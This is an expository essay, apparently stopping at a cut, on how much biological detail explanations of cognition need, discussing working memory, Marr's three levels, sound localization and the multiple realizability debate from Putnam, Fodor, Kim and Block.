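# How much biological detail an explanation of cognition needs

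## The question and the terms it needs

Cognition covers abilities such as remembering, perceiving, deciding and understanding speech, and scientists explain these abilities in two broad ways. A functional description covers what a system does and by what steps, but not what it is made of. A description of the implementation covers the physical parts and processes that carry out the function. In brains these are mainly neurons, the synapses that pass signals between them, the supporting cells (glia), and the chemistry of all three. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that human thought depends on a brain, but philosophers and scientists disagree about how much detail about the brain a good explanation of thought needs.

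Holding a phone number in mind between hearing it and dialling it is a convenient first example, because researchers have described this ability in both ways. The best-known functional description comes from the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, who in 1974 proposed a model of working memory, the short-lived memory people use while doing a task. Its part for words and digits, the phonological loop, has a store in which traces of speech sounds fade within a couple of seconds, and a rehearsal process that refreshes them when a person silently repeats the number.

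This simple loop account explains a fair amount without mentioning neurons. Mattys, Baddeley and Trenkic (2017), in *Is the superior verbal memory span of Mandarin speakers due to faster rehearsal?*, describe an experiment in which people got more than 90% correct on sequences of five one-syllable words but only around 50% on five-syllable words. On this account, long words take longer to say, so their traces fade further before they are rehearsed again. The difference disappears if people have to keep repeating "the" during the task, as one would expect if the repetition ties up rehearsal. Some psychologists think long words interfere with one another more and that fading has little to do with it.

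The same ability has also been studied in individual brain cells. Boran, Fedele and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset of human medial temporal lobe neurons, scalp and intracranial EEG*, recorded from nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw four, six or eight consonants for two seconds, held them in mind for three seconds, and then judged whether a probe letter had been among them. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with four letters to 84.7% with eight. One example neuron fired more during the wait when the patient was holding six or eight letters than when holding four. *Information flows from hippocampus to auditory cortex during replay* connects the two descriptions more directly, using a version of the task with fifteen participants. They silently rehearsed the letters, as the loop account supposes, and signals travelled from the hippocampus,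 a structure deep in the brain, to the part of the cortex that handles sound.

The second description adds, among other things, an account of what the "store" physically is, though there are competing versions. Neurons might hold an item by continuing to fire, or they might fall silent while temporary changes in their synapses preserve it. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, tested this in two macaques that had to remember a location rather than digits. Individual neurons rarely fired through the whole wait, but the population did, and the researchers found no sign of silences that the neurons shared. They did find moments when the firing carried much less information about the location, and these were associated with a higher likelihood of error. The loop account does not explain such momentary lapses. The cellular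 account is far from complete, though. Berger, Billig and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans*, recorded 1,269 human neurons during memory for a tone, and most of the neurons whose activity changed during the wait fired less than usual.

These recordings don't explain why long words are harder to recall than short ones, or show which functional description is correct. Hughes (2024), in *The phonological store of working memory*, argues that there is no separate store and that people use the system that plans speech, helped by the way hearing organizes sounds. The evidence here is behavioural. Lists of similar-sounding letters, such as B, G, D, are harder to recall in order than lists such as B, Q, F, and with spoken lists some of this difficulty remains even when people cannot rehearse. Defenders of the store attributed the remaining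 difficulty to confusion inside the store. But in experiments that Hughes reviews, it vanished when the experimenters added an irrelevant spoken item before and after the list, and came back when a different voice spoke those extra items. A change of voice should not affect a store of abstract speech sounds, so Hughes attributes the effect to hearing.

### Some vocabulary

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. It could be an ability, a pattern of errors or the effect of an injury, and small changes in it can affect how well an explanation works. The loop account explains well why people recall short words better than long ones, but it seems to explain less well why Mandarin speakers can repeat back more digits than English speakers. Mattys and colleagues measured average spans of 8.84 digits for Mandarin speakers in Mandarin and 6.94 for English speakers in English.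 The Mandarin speakers also spoke their digits faster, at 6.44 syllables per second against 4.47, but further analysis suggested that speed of rehearsal did not adequately account for the gap in span between the languages.

A constraint is a fact that rules out some explanations but need not be part of the one we keep. Suppose someone proposed that people hold a phone number in memory for ten seconds by building new proteins in their neurons. Animal experiments are strong evidence against this, because drugs that block protein synthesis leave initial learning and short-term recall intact and disrupt only the formation of long-term memories. We can therefore reject the proposal, and the explanation we keep need not include proteins.

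Abstraction and idealization are easy to confuse because both make a description simpler. Abstraction means leaving details out without saying anything false. Baddeley and Hitch's description of the phonological loop is abstract in this sense, because it leaves out cells without denying that they are involved. Idealization means describing a system in a way known to be false in order to make it tractable. A modeller who knows that "seven" has two syllables but treats every English digit from one to nine as having one is idealizing. Without that knowledge, it would be a mistake. A single model can both abstract and idealize, and every model leaves something out. The philosopher Chirimuuta, in *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, starts from the idea that no theory or model in neuroscience can represent the whole complexity of a neural system. If that is right, every description is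 simplified, and researchers can only choose which details to keep.

"Level" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two meanings. The first is a level of analysis, which is a kind of question about a system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a shopper choosing a breakfast cereal, which can be described as a selection among options with costs and benefits, as a procedure that generates and evaluates options, or as activity in neural circuits. These descriptions correspond to the vision scientist David Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementational levels, which cover what the system computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on.

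Levels of organization are layers of parts and wholes. Molecules make up cells, cells make up tissues and organs, and the series in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) continues through organisms and populations to the biosphere. The two schemes cut across each other. What a single neuron computes is a computational question about something small, and a map of brain regions belongs to the implementation even though the regions are large. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) gives an example in which researchers find four regions that handle the sounds, words, grammar and meaning of a sentence, and establish the order in which they work. The researchers would then know where and when language processing happens, but not how any region does its part. So someone who praises "higher-level" explanation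 may mean a more functional description or just a description of bigger pieces of brain.

### Four questions that get run together

"Does biology matter for explaining the mind?" sounds like one question. There are at least four in it:

- Must an explanation mention neural detail?
- Must it be consistent with neural facts that it does not mention?
- Should research begin with neurons?
- Does the ability itself depend on the living material?

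People often move from a safe answer to one of these questions to a much bolder answer to another, but answering one does not settle the others.

One can think that an explanation must be consistent with neural detail without thinking that it must mention any. For example, someone can think that fading traces and slow rehearsal fully explain why long words are harder to remember, but that this explanation would have to be dropped if brains turned out to contain nothing that could fade and be refreshed in that way. Someone who only wanted to forecast test scores might require neither mention nor consistency, since a formula can forecast well without describing anything real. Such a formula may not count as an explanation, however. Van Bree points out that the pointer on a speedometer allows very accurate predictions of a car's speed but plays no part in making the car go.

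Deciding where research should begin doesn't settle what the final explanation should contain. Van Bree wants any finished account of a neural mechanism to include both the algorithm and the physical parts, but describes three routes to such an account. Bottom-up researchers map the parts first, partly because they distrust the categories psychologists have inherited, such as "attention" and "memory", and would rather derive better ones from neural data. Top-down researchers reply that looking for the physical basis of an ability before characterizing the ability is like searching for answers before posing a question. Middle-out researchers start with rival algorithms and use brain imaging to choose between them. A top-down researcher can therefore refuse to start with neurons but still insist that the finished explanation include them. Conversely, a researcher might discover a procedure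 by recording from cells and then explain people's errors by the procedure alone.

The question about living material is different again, because it concerns the ability itself rather than the explanation of it. Van Bree compares a computer's random access memory with DNA. Both store information for later retrieval, and the rules by which a computer reads its memory resemble those by which a cell reads its DNA. A physical explanation of how the computer does this has to include transistors on silicon, and one for DNA has to include the four bases that make up its code. Someone can therefore say that a full explanation of either system must include its material, yet deny that storing information depends on being made from that material. Someone could also believe that only living tissue could ever remember phone numbers the way people do, but that the trouble with long words can be explained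 without biology.

The answer depends on what "in the way people do" includes. The contacts list in a mobile phone keeps a number indefinitely and handles long names as easily as short ones. If the ability is just keeping a number and giving it back, the phone has it, so living material is unnecessary. If the ability includes the human pattern of fading, rehearsal and error, the contacts list doesn't have it, and the example leaves open whether some other artificial system could.

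### The range of positions

Defenders of the autonomy of psychology, at one end of the debate, hold that psychology can explain behaviour in its own terms, whatever the brain consists of. The philosopher John Bickle, at the other end, defends "ruthless reductionism", the view that molecular processes can explain behaviour directly. Mechanists are in between. They hold that explaining an ability means describing the organized parts whose activities are responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an explanation of how something works must give some details of the underlying mechanism but need not give all of them, and adding more does not always improve it. Pluralists, also in between, think that different scientific purposes call for different explanations and that no one amount of detail suits them all.

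Bickle's main case in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (2021) is CREB, a protein that helps switch genes on and off. Mice that lack certain forms of it do normally on tests of initial and short-term memory but badly on long-term versions of the same tests. A mechanist would connect the molecule to the behaviour in stages, using molecules to explain what a neuron does, neurons to explain what a circuit does, and so on up to the mouse finding its way through a maze. Bickle connects the molecule directly to the behaviour. He accepts that the neurons and circuits exist and are useful for explaining other things, but he claims that once experimenters have changed a behaviour by intervening on the molecular pathway, an explanation of that behaviour can leave out the intermediate stages.

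Bickle does not think all neuroscience has to be ruthlessly reductionist. He describes the field as both reductionist and mechanistic, "and no doubt a whole lot else", and sees no reason why neuroscientists should agree on one way of fitting their results together. Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022) also tie ruthless reductionism to the experimental practice of the first two decades of molecular and cellular cognition, the field that produced the CREB results. They note that newer tools have since widened the range of experiments in that field.

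The right amount of biology may well depend on what is being explained. The question of why people lose track of long words concerns a pattern across many trials, and a memory store with a rehearsal process at least looks like the right sort of answer. But if we ask why a mouse without CREB learns a task and later fails it, we are asking about the effect of removing a molecule, and it would be odd to leave the molecule out of the answer. Someone could consistently agree with Baddeley about the words and with Bickle about the mice.

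## Marr's three levels and how far they can be separated

David Marr began with theories of what particular groups of neurons do, and later argued that nobody could understand vision by studying neurons alone. He gave his reasons in the first chapter of *Vision*, published in 1982, two years after his death. Many later disputes about how much biology psychology needs go back to this chapter, which people often remember as more dismissive of biology than it is.

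Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, explains the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds up prices, and Marr argues that addition is the right operation because it has the properties shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should also stay the same if the goods reach the cashier in a different order or in two separate piles.

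At the algorithmic level, the cash register might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, or it might work in binary. The same algorithm can also be implemented in different ways, since a child adding on paper may follow the same steps as the transistors in the register.

Marr also says that the shoppers' expectations define addition uniquely. However, clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, obeys the same algebraic rules. This doesn't matter for cash registers, but Marr hoped that facts about a task would also single out what the brain computes. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), who defend his framework in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, think he was too optimistic about how easily researchers would spot such facts.

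In 1976 Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio proposed four levels, not three. A working paper that Marr wrote alone that August, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), explains them with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The mathematics of the transform is the same however one calculates it. An engineer with fast digital memory would use a serial procedure called the fast Fourier transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates would use an optical procedure that works on the whole image at once. The extra level covered mechanisms such as adders and memories, and came between the algorithm and the basic components. Marr had dropped it as a separate level by 1982.

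### What Marr claimed

Marr describes the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware affects which algorithm is suitable. He notes that a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wiring takes few resources to grow and can spread in three dimensions, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates. Brains can therefore use algorithms that carry out many steps at once, where a computer would often do better to take them in turn. Still, knowing only the hardware, or only the task, leaves many possible algorithms.

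Marr's own work on stereo vision shows how he thought the levels could be separated. The brain has to match points in the left eye's image to points in the right eye's, and Marr and Poggio devised two algorithms for this. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like their second algorithm rather than their first. They had been wrong about the algorithm, but their account of the level above it, which covers what the brain has to compute and why, did not have to change.

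Marr also thought that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two levels. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb has mainly to do with the physical workings of vision. So does the fact that a mixture of three primary colours can match any colour, which follows mostly from humans having three types of cone cell. Marr accepted that a neural network with two stable states must be part of the explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations as you look at it. But he thought few people would be satisfied unless they also heard that the flat drawing has two equally plausible interpretations in three dimensions.

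Marr argues that the computational level matters most. He reasons that the computations behind perception depend more on the problems an animal has to solve than on the hardware that solves them, so an algorithm is easier to understand by studying the problem than by studying the hardware. He compares studying perception through neurons to studying bird flight through feathers.

Marr's complaint is about people who study neurons and nothing else, as if feathers alone could reveal how birds fly. People who quote the comparison tend to skip the word "only". In the same passage, he grants that the wiring and interactions of cells in the visual system can explain how they behave. But he thinks we can't learn from the wiring why the patches of the scene these cells respond to have the particular shapes they do. He explains those shapes with the mathematics of filtering an image. He also writes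 that analysis of the task "does not usurp an understanding at the other levels". He compares the relation between levels to the physics of a gas in a bottle. Physicists describe the gas's temperature and pressure without an equation for every particle, but they try to show that this description is consistent with a description of the particles. Marr wants explanations of cognition to be consistent with the neural facts, allows that some need not mention them, and recommends starting from the task.

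Marr's history suggests that he took neurons seriously. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. In 1982 he still thought something like it might be correct, but it disappointed him because it would not have helped anyone program a mechanical arm. Shagrir and Bechtel conclude in *Marr's Computational-Level Theories and Delineating Phenomena* that he wanted to recast the search for mechanisms rather than reject it.

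### Locating a sound with two ears

Suppose a sound comes from some way off, at an angle θ to the right of straight ahead. When it reaches the right ear it still has a little farther to go to reach the left one. If the ears are a distance d apart, the extra distance is d sin θ, and dividing by the speed of sound, c, gives the difference in arrival time:

delay = (d/c) sin θ

A sound at an angle θ from straight ahead reaches one ear later than the other by (d/c) sin θ, where d is the distance between the ears and c is the speed of sound. With d = 0.2 m, c = 343 m/s and θ = 30°, the delay is about 0.29 ms. Most of a computational-level account is already here, since the listener has to work out direction from delay, and can do so because geometry relates the two. The formula is an idealization because it treats the ears as two points with nothing between them, while real sound has to travel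 around the head. It gives a maximum delay of about 0.58 ms, for a sound directly to one side, whereas *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* (Harper, Scott and colleagues, 2014) gives a human maximum of about 0.69 ms.

One can predict a fair amount from this formula without knowing anything about neurons. Near the midline, moving the sound by one degree changes the delay by about 10 microseconds, but at 80° to the side the change is less than 2 microseconds. A listener who times all delays equally well should therefore be best at locating sounds in front, as people are. The formula also gives the same delay for a sound 30° to the right in front and one in the matching position behind, so a listener must use some other information to tell them apart. Smaller heads produce shorter delays, and the largest delay for a gerbil is about 0.12 ms.

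The formula leaves open how an animal measures the delay. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that it could use a row of neurons, each of which fires most when signals from the two ears arrive together. Nerve fibres would carry those signals along paths of different lengths. If a sound comes from 30° to the right, the right ear's signal starts 0.29 ms before the left ear's. The two signals then arrive together at the neuron whose path from the right ear takes 0.29 ms longer than its path from the left. That neuron fires most, and its place in the row gives the direction of the sound.

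One can describe Jeffress's algorithm without mentioning nerve fibres. It shifts one ear's signal against the other's by many different delays and finds the delay at which they match best, which a computer could do with stored numbers. In Jeffress's proposal, the delays come from the time impulses take to travel along nerve fibres, and this belongs to the implementation.

Forty years later Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found such delay lines in the brainstem of the barn owl, which can catch prey in complete darkness. Fibres from the two ears enter the same structure from opposite sides, and the signals arrive later the farther they travel across it. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, a critique of Marr's approach, Pillow (2024) still counts this as a noteworthy success for thinking about the computation first.

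Many researchers took the owl's arrangement as a model for mammals too, but recordings from small mammals didn't fit it well. Many of their neurons respond most to delays longer than the animal's head can produce. In Jeffress's scheme such a neuron would be useless, because the delay it signals would never occur. This suggested that the brain instead compares the total activity of two large groups of neurons, one in each hemisphere. Each group responds more as a sound moves towards the opposite side, and the balance between them gives the direction. On this account, a neuron that responds most to an impossibly long delay is useful because its firing rises steeply across the delays the animal does hear, so a small movement of the sound changes its firing noticeably.

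Jeffress's row and the two-group balance both turn a delay into a direction, so knowing the formula isn't enough to determine which one an animal uses. In 2004 Nicol Harper and David McAlpine got further by asking which arrangement would let a population of noisy neurons distinguish real delays most precisely. The answer depended on head size and sound frequency. With large heads and high frequencies, neurons should be tuned to a spread of delays, much as Jeffress supposed. With small heads and low frequencies, neurons should form two groups, both tuned to delays outside the possible range. At frequencies in between, Harper and McAlpine predicted patterns that neither existing theory had proposed.

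Harper and colleagues then looked for these patterns in recordings from five species. At low frequencies, 86% of the preferred delays in kangaroo rats lay outside the range the head can produce, as did 65% in macaques, the largest animals in the comparison. Above about 1,000 Hz, the preferred delays in macaques were spread roughly evenly, as predicted. In guinea pigs, cats and macaques, the arrangement changed with frequency. But the predicted cluster near zero delay in macaques between 800 and 1,000 Hz did not appear, and the pattern in cats changed at higher frequencies than predicted. Harper and colleagues suggest, plausibly but after seeing the result, that cats, being predators, concentrate on what is in front of them.

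These results are good evidence for reasoning from the task, but Harper and McAlpine also assumed that neurons fire noisily and that the curve relating a neuron's firing to the delay has a typical shape. Without these assumptions, they could not have predicted any arrangement of neurons from the formula and a head size.

It is also unclear how the rest of the brain reads these neurons. Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013), in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, simulated up to 480 cells and compared several ways of recovering the delay from their activity. For sounds containing many frequencies, a method that took account of which cells had fired made about half the error of one that only compared the two hemispheres' totals. This result was for a simulated guinea pig, and the advantage was larger for a simulated cat. They also point out that damage to one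 side of a midbrain structure, the inferior colliculus, impairs the locating of sounds on the opposite side only. If the brain depended on comparing the two sides, such damage would be expected to impair the locating of sounds on both. Goodman and colleagues do not claim that the brain uses their method, and they called the mammalian code "still contentious". Harper and colleagues' results a year later concern which delays neurons respond to most strongly, so they leave this part of the dispute open.

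### The dispute over where to start

Computational neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow debated Marr's levels at a 2019 symposium in Marr's memory, and the *Journal of Physiology* later published both sides. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Lengyel (2024) considers the levels still valuable nearly 40 years on. The introductory text *Blueprints of the Mind* describes his position as pluralist, building on Marr's insight and extending it to current work. Pillow, who once revered the levels, wants neuroscientists to stop using them as the default framework, though he would not discard them altogether.

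Pillow complains, in part, that Marr favours the computational level at the expense of the other two. He observes that speakers who open with Marr's levels nearly always go on to praise the computational approach, and he acknowledges that his own work starts from data. His more serious objection is that starting from the task has not worked for hard problems. A researcher can write down what a listener has to compute to locate a sound, but it is much harder to write down what someone computes to recognize a dog in a photograph. Marr's own attempts relied on finding edges, blobs and a "2½-D sketch" of the visible surfaces, which Pillow calls dead ends of computer vision. Systems that learn from large collections of images have overtaken them.

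Pillow also lists discoveries that nobody had predicted by thinking about the brain's tasks. They include grid cells, which fire when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places, and replay, in which the hippocampus repeats earlier patterns of activity. If recording from cells reveals such things, it is hard to maintain that studying the problem is generally the easier way to find the algorithm.

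I think this is a strong case against Marr's advice about where to begin, but a much weaker one against the levels themselves. A scientist who finds grid cells while recording from a rat will still want to know what they compute and why a rat would need it. Failure in computer vision also doesn't show that Marr was wrong about the visual system, since a method can perform worse than its rivals in engineering and still describe something the retina does. van Bree reports widespread agreement that Marr's framework is valuable, but ample disagreement about how to design research around it. The two are compatible if the levels don't dictate an order of work.

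Object recognition may pose a deeper problem, though. The delay formula specifies the correct output for each input, but "recognize objects" does not specify the correct answer for each image. If no compact description exists, a trained network might be the shortest account we can give of what it computes, and there would be little to say at the computational level. Marr complained that researchers could often find out how a program of this kind would handle a case only by running it.

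Poggio came to think that the framework needed a place for learning. *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (Poggio, 2012) proposes an update to reflect thirty years of change in neuroscience and computing. In Pillow's summary, it puts learning above the computational level and adds evolution and finer divisions of the hardware, for a total of seven levels. A researcher who can't write down what a system computes may still be able to state what it learned from and by what rule. This would explain how the system came to recognize dogs, but it would not by itself specify the function the system ended up with.

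Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, question the priority of the computational level on different grounds. A purely computational account does not cover response times, which are among psychologists' main measurements. Such accounts are also hard to test on their own. In one study they review, people learned to diagnose imaginary patients by asking about symptoms. Cooper, Yule and Fox simulated the results with three kinds of model: one calculated probabilities, one strengthened associations and one tested hypotheses. All three reproduced the main effects once the modellers had added suitable assumptions, such as memories that decay or a preference for evidence that confirms a guess. Cooper and Peebles rely on Marr's distinction themselves when they conclude that cognitive explanation has to involve the algorithmic level.

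*The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) criticizes the theory that the brain works by updating probabilities, and describes Marr's levels as the theory's "rhetorical escape hatch". When the neural evidence is weak, defenders can reply that their theory is only computational, yet at other times write as if it described processes in the brain. But Marr's levels also help make clear that anyone who claims neurons update probabilities needs evidence about neurons.

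### Whether there are really three

Pillow objects that the number three is arbitrary. Marr and Poggio began with four levels, Poggio ended up with seven, and others have proposed two. Pillow also asks which level a recurrent neural network, a model whose units feed activity back to one another, belongs to. One could call it computational, algorithmic or implementational, depending on how one frames the problem, and Pillow has found arguing about this unproductive.

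McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, gave what I think is the best answer to this long before Pillow raised it. The number of levels of organization in a system is an empirical matter, and a computer may have many. An accounting program may be written in Lisp, which runs on machine code, which runs on logic gates. McClamrock suggests treating Marr's three levels as questions to ask about any of these layers. We can also ask them about a single neuron in the owl's brainstem. The neuron detects whether two signals arrive together, which is useful because coincidence reveals a delay. We can then ask what steps it follows to do this, and what in its membrane carries them out.

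On this reading, the framework still holds if brains have five or fifty levels of organization. The recurrent network is no longer a puzzle either, because a researcher can use the same network to ask what a circuit computes or to propose how it does so. Pillow's objection still applies to anyone who tries to sort all of neuroscience into three categories. He would rather distinguish models that describe patterns in data from models of what a system should ideally do, but that distinction between kinds of model doesn't replace the one between asking what a circuit computes and asking how.

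### Whether the levels come apart in brains

Computer science students learn what sorting a list means, then several procedures for doing it, and hardly need to think about the chips. Pillow doubts that anyone can study brains this way. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon as saying that if you believe "the connection is the computation", then what Marr recommended is simply wrong. Pillow adds that an artificial network's architecture and learning rule are often fundamental to what it can compute. He also cites work on the rational use of limited resources, in which the limits of the machinery help determine what counts as a good solution.

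Much of this shows that facts at one level influence facts at another, which Marr accepted. To undermine the distinction itself, one would have to show that we cannot describe the algorithm without describing the hardware, or that a description of the hardware leaves nothing for the algorithm to explain.

Bechtel and Shagrir argue that each of Marr's levels explains something the others leave out. Their example is a brainstem circuit that controls the eyes. It receives signals about how fast the eyes should move and integrates them, adding up velocity over time, to produce signals about where the eyes should point. Recording from the cells can reveal that the circuit integrates, but not why it integrates rather than, say, multiplies. The reason lies outside the circuit, in the eyes, whose change in position is their velocity added up over time.

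For the algorithmic level, Bechtel and Shagrir appeal to patterns of organization. If two components inhibit each other, the pair can act as a switch that takes a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has dropped much lower. Biologists worked this out for networks of genes, but the behaviour follows from the arrangement over a broad range of conditions, whatever the two components are. Someone who listed every molecule in one such network could simulate it correctly and still miss what it has in common with other switches. They still think the molecules matter, because some parts cannot support the arrangement and many features of a phenomenon come from the details of its implementation.

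Maley (2021) challenges the distinction more directly in *The Physicality of Representation*, arguing that the algorithmic and implementational levels collapse into one in analogue computation. In a digital computer, a string of ones and zeros can stand for 0.29 ms whether the machine stores it as voltages or as magnetized spots on a disk, so a programmer can describe the representation and ignore the hardware. An analogue device represents a value by the amount of some physical quantity. The owl's delay lines seem to work this way. An extra 0.29 ms of travel along a nerve fibre makes up for 0.29 ms of travel through the air, and no one could describe how the owl represents the delay without mentioning that signals take time to travel.

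Maley's conclusion applies to neuroscience only so far as analogue computation is a good way to understand what neurons do. Even in the owl, the merger of levels seems to me incomplete. An engineer could build Jeffress's row out of electrical cables of different lengths, and the same description of how it represents delays would still apply. That description has to include a physical fact about travel time, which is more than one would expect from Marr's cash register example. It does not have to include the proteins in the owl's nerve fibres, although explaining why the signals travel at the speed they do would require those as well.

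## The argument from multiple realizability

Multiple realizability is the thesis that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state or function. For example, quite different brains may have evolved to support similar minds. Philosophers have used the thesis since the late 1960s to argue that psychology does not reduce to neuroscience. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes this as still the mainstream view, although he is one of its leading critics.

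The philosopher Hilary Putnam started the debate in 1967 by attacking the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as water is H2O. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam pointed out that if pain is a particular physical and chemical state, then every creature in pain must be in that state, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share it, as would any alien that can feel pain. The theory covers every kind of mental state, so it would fail if even one, such as hunger, had different physical bases in mammals and octopuses.

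Putnam admitted that the identity theory could turn out to be true. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly identical structures, and the physical basis of pain might have evolved in the same way. But he thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one mental state shared by octopuses and mammals would differ physically between them. His argument therefore depends on a prediction about biology and does not prove the identity theory false.

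Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which means that a state is pain because damage to the body tends to cause it and it tends to cause certain behaviour and certain other mental states. He imagined writing these relations out as a table of probabilities. One entry might give a probability of 0.9 that a creature in state A will move to state B if its skin is burned. Any system whose internal states follow the right table is then in pain, whatever it is made of. Putnam also had a reason to expect different species to share such tables. We count an animal as thirsty only if it tries to drink and stops when it has had enough, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organization than of similar chemistry.

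The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, breaks the argument against reduction into three premises:

1. Mental kinds are multiply realizable.
2. If they are, they are not identical to physical kinds.
3. If they are not identical to physical kinds, psychology does not reduce to physical theory.

The second premise relies on the fact that if two things are identical, one can't occur without the other. A mass of one kilogram is the same thing as a mass of 2.2 pounds, so nothing could have one without the other. If pain can occur without a certain kind of neural firing, pain is not that kind of firing. The third premise depends on what reduction requires, and Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of that.

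### Fodor on laws

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, starts with a law of psychology, or of any other science apart from basic physics, which says that situations of kind S1 bring about situations of kind S2. To reduce it to physics, one would need two bridge laws that match each psychological kind to a physical kind, and a physical law that connects the physical kinds:

S1 ↔ P1

S2 ↔ P2

P1 → P2

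The psychological law then follows from the other three. But P1 and P2 have to be kinds that physics has laws about, and most true descriptions don't pick out such kinds. For example, many objects have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about objects that have done so.

Fodor's main example comes from economics. Gresham's law says roughly that bad money drives out good. If people must accept two coins at the same value, they will spend the one with less precious metal in it and hoard the other. The law is about monetary exchange, and physically an exchange can consist of handing over strings of shell beads, handing over dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description of all exchanges would therefore be a long list joined by "or". The list would also have to include kinds of money that nobody has invented yet, because a law has to hold for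 possible cases as well as actual ones. So the bridge from economics to physics looks like this:

S1 ↔ P1 or P2 or P3 or …

Physics has no laws about this assortment. Fodor thought psychology was probably in the same position, because nervous systems may well achieve the same psychological end by many neural means, and suitably organized machines might achieve it without neurons.

Fodor argues that a physicist cannot make the whole list one kind just by declaring it one, because joining two laws with "or" does not make a third. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But it is hardly a law, though it is true, that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

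None of this requires anything non-physical. Fodor accepts that every particular payment and every particular thought is a physical event, and denies only that economic and psychological kinds correspond to physical kinds. If he is right, psychologists can state laws that cannot be expressed in the terms of neuroscience, even if we could observe every neuron.

Fodor left more for neuroscience to do than his reputation suggests. He says that the point of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events obey a psychological law, and he expects a different mechanism for each way of realizing the law. He also expects psychological laws to have exceptions. If a law links state S1 to state S2, some physical state that counts as S1 may not lead to anything that counts as S2, and the lower-level science then has to explain why. According to Polger, the strongest versions of the view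 imply that cognitive science neither can nor should look to neuroscience for guidance. That does not follow from Fodor's argument, which gives psychology its own generalizations but leaves biology to explain how they work and why they fail.

### Kim's jade

Jaegwon Kim accepted multiple realizability for the sake of argument and used it against psychology. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, compares pain with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence about the color of jadeite and none about nephrite, so they should not expect the next piece of nephrite to be green. In a real law, observed cases support predictions about new ones. "Jade is green" looked like a well-confirmed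 law but is not one, because jade includes two different minerals.

Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. If Martians feel pain through quite different physical processes, Kim sees no reason to expect the claim to hold for them. It holds for us because of how our brains work, and theirs work differently. Fodor says that the list of physical states that realize pain is too mixed to appear in laws. But by the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of those states, so Kim asks why pain should be any better suited to laws than the list is.

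He concludes that there is no general science of pain, just as there is no science of jade. There can be a science of human pain and another of reptile pain, and each can reduce to the biology of its own species. This would greatly affect how much biology an explanation needs, because we could trust a psychological generalization only for creatures whose brains work in the same way.

In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Ned Block (1996) replies that the laws of nature limit what a thinking thing can be like. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think in Walt Disney films but not in the real world. Evolution, learning and deliberate design can work only within those limits, so systems made of different materials may end up alike in many ways.

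His best example is Roger Shepard's work on generalization. An animal that has enjoyed one piece of fruit will probably try another that resembles it. Shepard found that the probability of treating a new item like the old one falls off roughly exponentially as the two become less alike, in data ranging from pigeons seeing colours to people hearing Morse code. He also showed that this pattern would serve a creature well, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. So we can reasonably expect it in the next species we test, even if its brain is very different.

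Other findings depend on how a particular brain works. Some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek, because neighboring areas of cortex receive signals from the hand and the cheek. We should not expect this in a creature whose brain is laid out differently. Block concludes that pain or perception can support induction well for some properties and badly for others, and that being a scientific kind is a matter of degree.

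This is a good answer to Kim's claim that psychology has no general subject matter, but psychologists who want to extend their findings to other creatures still need a reason to expect a pattern to hold in a different kind of brain. Such reasons are easy to make up. Block first suggests that evolution would favour pain that distracts us, because we would then deal with its cause, but he then points out that someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better not to be distracted. He also admits that nobody knows how tightly nature limits minds.

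### What a lower-level explanation can still do

Putnam later offered an example to show that physical detail can make an explanation worse. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, fits through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The shapes and sizes explain why, and Putnam thought an account of every molecule in the peg would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all.

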